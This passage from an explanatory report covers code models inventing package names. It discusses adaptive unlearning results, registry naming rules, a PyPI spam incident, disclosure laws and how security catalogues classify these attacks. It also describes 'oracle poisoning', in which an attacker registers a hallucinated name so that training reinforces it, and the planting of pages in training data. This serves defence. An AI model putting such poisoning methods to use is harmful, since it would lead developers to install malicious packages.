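L_real and L_other are ordinary training losses, which fall as the text becomes more likely. For an invented name, the loss is equivalent to

L_invented = log(1 + r^β)

where r is the name's current probability divided by its original probability, and β controls the strength of the effect. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.10 once the name is a tenth as likely as before. It can't fall below zero, so the pressure fades as the name disappears. An older method called gradient ascent has no such floor and can damage a model's other abilities if training goes too far.

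The researchers tested the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, and its average score on four coding benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. The 16-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but its coding average also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%. Gradient ascent reduced the larger model's rate only to 13.75% but left its coding average almost unchanged.

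These results provide little evidence about new subjects. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 prompts chosen because they produced many invented names, then tested on two rewordings of each, so the test tasks were the same as the training tasks. A maker would need to test unrelated tasks before assuming that a model had learned to avoid invented names in general.

The method also can't determine whether a registered package is the right one. For a request about Python web frameworks, training replaced the invented names wsgi and asgi with uvicorn and wsgiref. The researchers count both replacements as valid, but wsgiref comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it.

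An attacker can exploit this reliance on the registry by registering an invented name before the maker saves its copy of the index. The software then labels the name as real, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning" and warn that nothing in the training loop would reveal it. The attacker needs only a registry account, not access to the training data. This would be deliberate poisoning if whoever registered the name meant to affect training, but a slopsquatter who has never heard of adaptive unlearning could have the same effect by accident.

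Churilov found that people registered only about 1% of invented names within six months, but an attacker could choose the names a model produces most often. Spracklen and colleagues recommend checking the saved index for such registrations. A maker could also treat any package created after the model's training cutoff as unknown, because the model can't have learned about it. This would exclude some legitimate new packages but stop recent registrations from reversing the training signal.

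### Which names registries refuse

PyPI's *Common questions* gives four main reasons for refusing an unused name. The name may match a module in Python's standard library, resemble an existing project too closely, appear on a list of prohibited names, or belong to a user who hasn't released anything yet. PyPI prohibits requirements.txt, for example, because people often type `pip install requirements.txt` when they mean to install the packages listed in that file. Names that models often invent are predictable mistakes too, so administrators could prohibit them for the same reason.

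PyPI's similarity check ignores punctuation and treats the letters l and i as the digit 1, and the letter o as 0. It also looks for common misspellings of about 200 projects that many others depend on. According to npm's *New Package Moniker rules*, npm ignores punctuation too, so nobody can publish reactnative while react-native exists. npm also has a broader, undocumented filter, according to *can-i-publish*, a tool for checking names. The filter rejected dxkit for resembling degit, pdfkit and exit, each of which is two character changes away.

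None of these rules stopped Lanyado from registering huggingface-cli or Eriksen from registering react-codeshift. Both names combine familiar words, and neither is a close misspelling of a popular package.

Stricter similarity rules would catch only some invented names. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 88 Python names, and 49 of these were one character away from a registered package. A registry that refused every name that close to an existing one would still leave the other 39 available, and would also block legitimate projects with similar names. *TypoSmart* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) lists high false-positive rates among the problems with existing defences against misspelled names.

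Churilov's private reports show how large the gap was. PyPI's rules had left 41 of the roughly 110 to 120 reported Python names available. Socket reviewed 18 npm names and found that outsiders could register 12. Of the other six, four were under @ember, a prefix reserved for the Ember project, one was already a published package, and one was a placeholder.

A registry receives failed requests for packages that don't exist, which can help it spot invented names it couldn't recognise from spelling alone. Python developers have discussed blocking or reviewing new projects whose names already attract many such requests. This might have protected huggingface-cli, but probably not react-codeshift, which attracted very few downloads. An attacker could also send fake requests to delay someone else's project.

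Before releasing a model, its maker could run it on a large set of coding prompts and privately send package registries the names of any nonexistent packages it recommends. Running the prompts would cost a large company little, but the registries would still need staff to decide which names to block.

### Removing malware without freeing the name

npm scans packages for known malware and runs them to look for suspicious behaviour, according to *Threats and Mitigations*. The placeholders it leaves in place of malicious packages also stop anyone else from taking the names, which models may still suggest.

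Deleting a project from PyPI frees its name for any other user, unless administrators prohibit the name. In an older forum thread, *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, users complained that they had no way to look up prohibited names.

Prohibiting a name keeps existing checks working, while a placeholder can undermine them. With a placeholder, a simple registry lookup would show that the package exists. PackMonitor would allow the name if its list included placeholders, and adaptive unlearning would reinforce it. A prohibited name stays absent from the registry, so these checks still work and the install command fails.

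Volunteers have tried to protect package names themselves. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, one of them describes registering placeholders on PyPI for likely names beginning with "mcp-", a common prefix for software that connects models to tools. Another user replied that this broke PyPI's rules and that the volunteers should ask administrators to prohibit the names instead. Another objection was that legitimate projects would have to ask the volunteers for the names. If PyPI prohibited the names, volunteers wouldn't control them, but legitimate projects would still need a way to appeal.

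Registries also depend on reports from users. In June and July 2025, someone used more than 250 accounts to publish 1,525 empty projects on PyPI. Administrators learned of the problem on 8 July, when a user reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a project that didn't exist, according to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025). PyPI removed the projects, disabled the accounts and blocked new registrations from the email service those accounts had used.

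PyPI suggests that some of the names may have come from the commands of popular projects. If so, the publisher may have been counting on the same mistake that produced huggingface-cli. The publisher's projects contained no code, so their purpose is unclear, but according to PyPI they may have been a rehearsal for a later attack.

### What the law makes public

Current disclosure laws don't give outsiders enough information to trace a package name back to the training data. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. For text collected from the web, the European Commission's template asks large companies to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, and smaller companies can list fewer. Makers don't have to list individual pages or provide a way to search them.

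Such a summary might show that a model's maker collected text from github.com. It wouldn't show whether the data included LEARN.md, the file containing ts-migrate-parser, or any of the 237 repositories containing react-codeshift. A small scam site could also fall outside the top 10%.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover details such as the datasets' sources or owners, when the data was collected and whether synthetic data was used. This could help an investigator judge whether a source was available early enough to be in the training data, but the law doesn't require a record of each document.

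A service for searching the training data would be more useful. Someone could submit a package name and learn how many training documents contained it and when the maker collected the earliest one. The maker wouldn't have to publish the documents. However, attackers could use the service to check whether their planted pages had reached the training data, so the maker might limit it to registries and approved investigators.

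### How to classify an incident

Two widely used security catalogues classify invented names separately from poisoning. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has one entry for discovering a model's hallucinations, another for publishing something under a hallucinated name, and a third for poisoning training data. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models covers invented packages under "Misinformation" and planted training data under "Data and Model Poisoning".

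An incident can fall under more than one of these entries. If an attacker publishes malware as react-codeshift, investigators can record it as publishing under a hallucinated name and add the poisoning label later if the evidence supports it. Recording the two findings separately lets a registry remove the malware immediately while the model's maker investigates why the model suggested the name.
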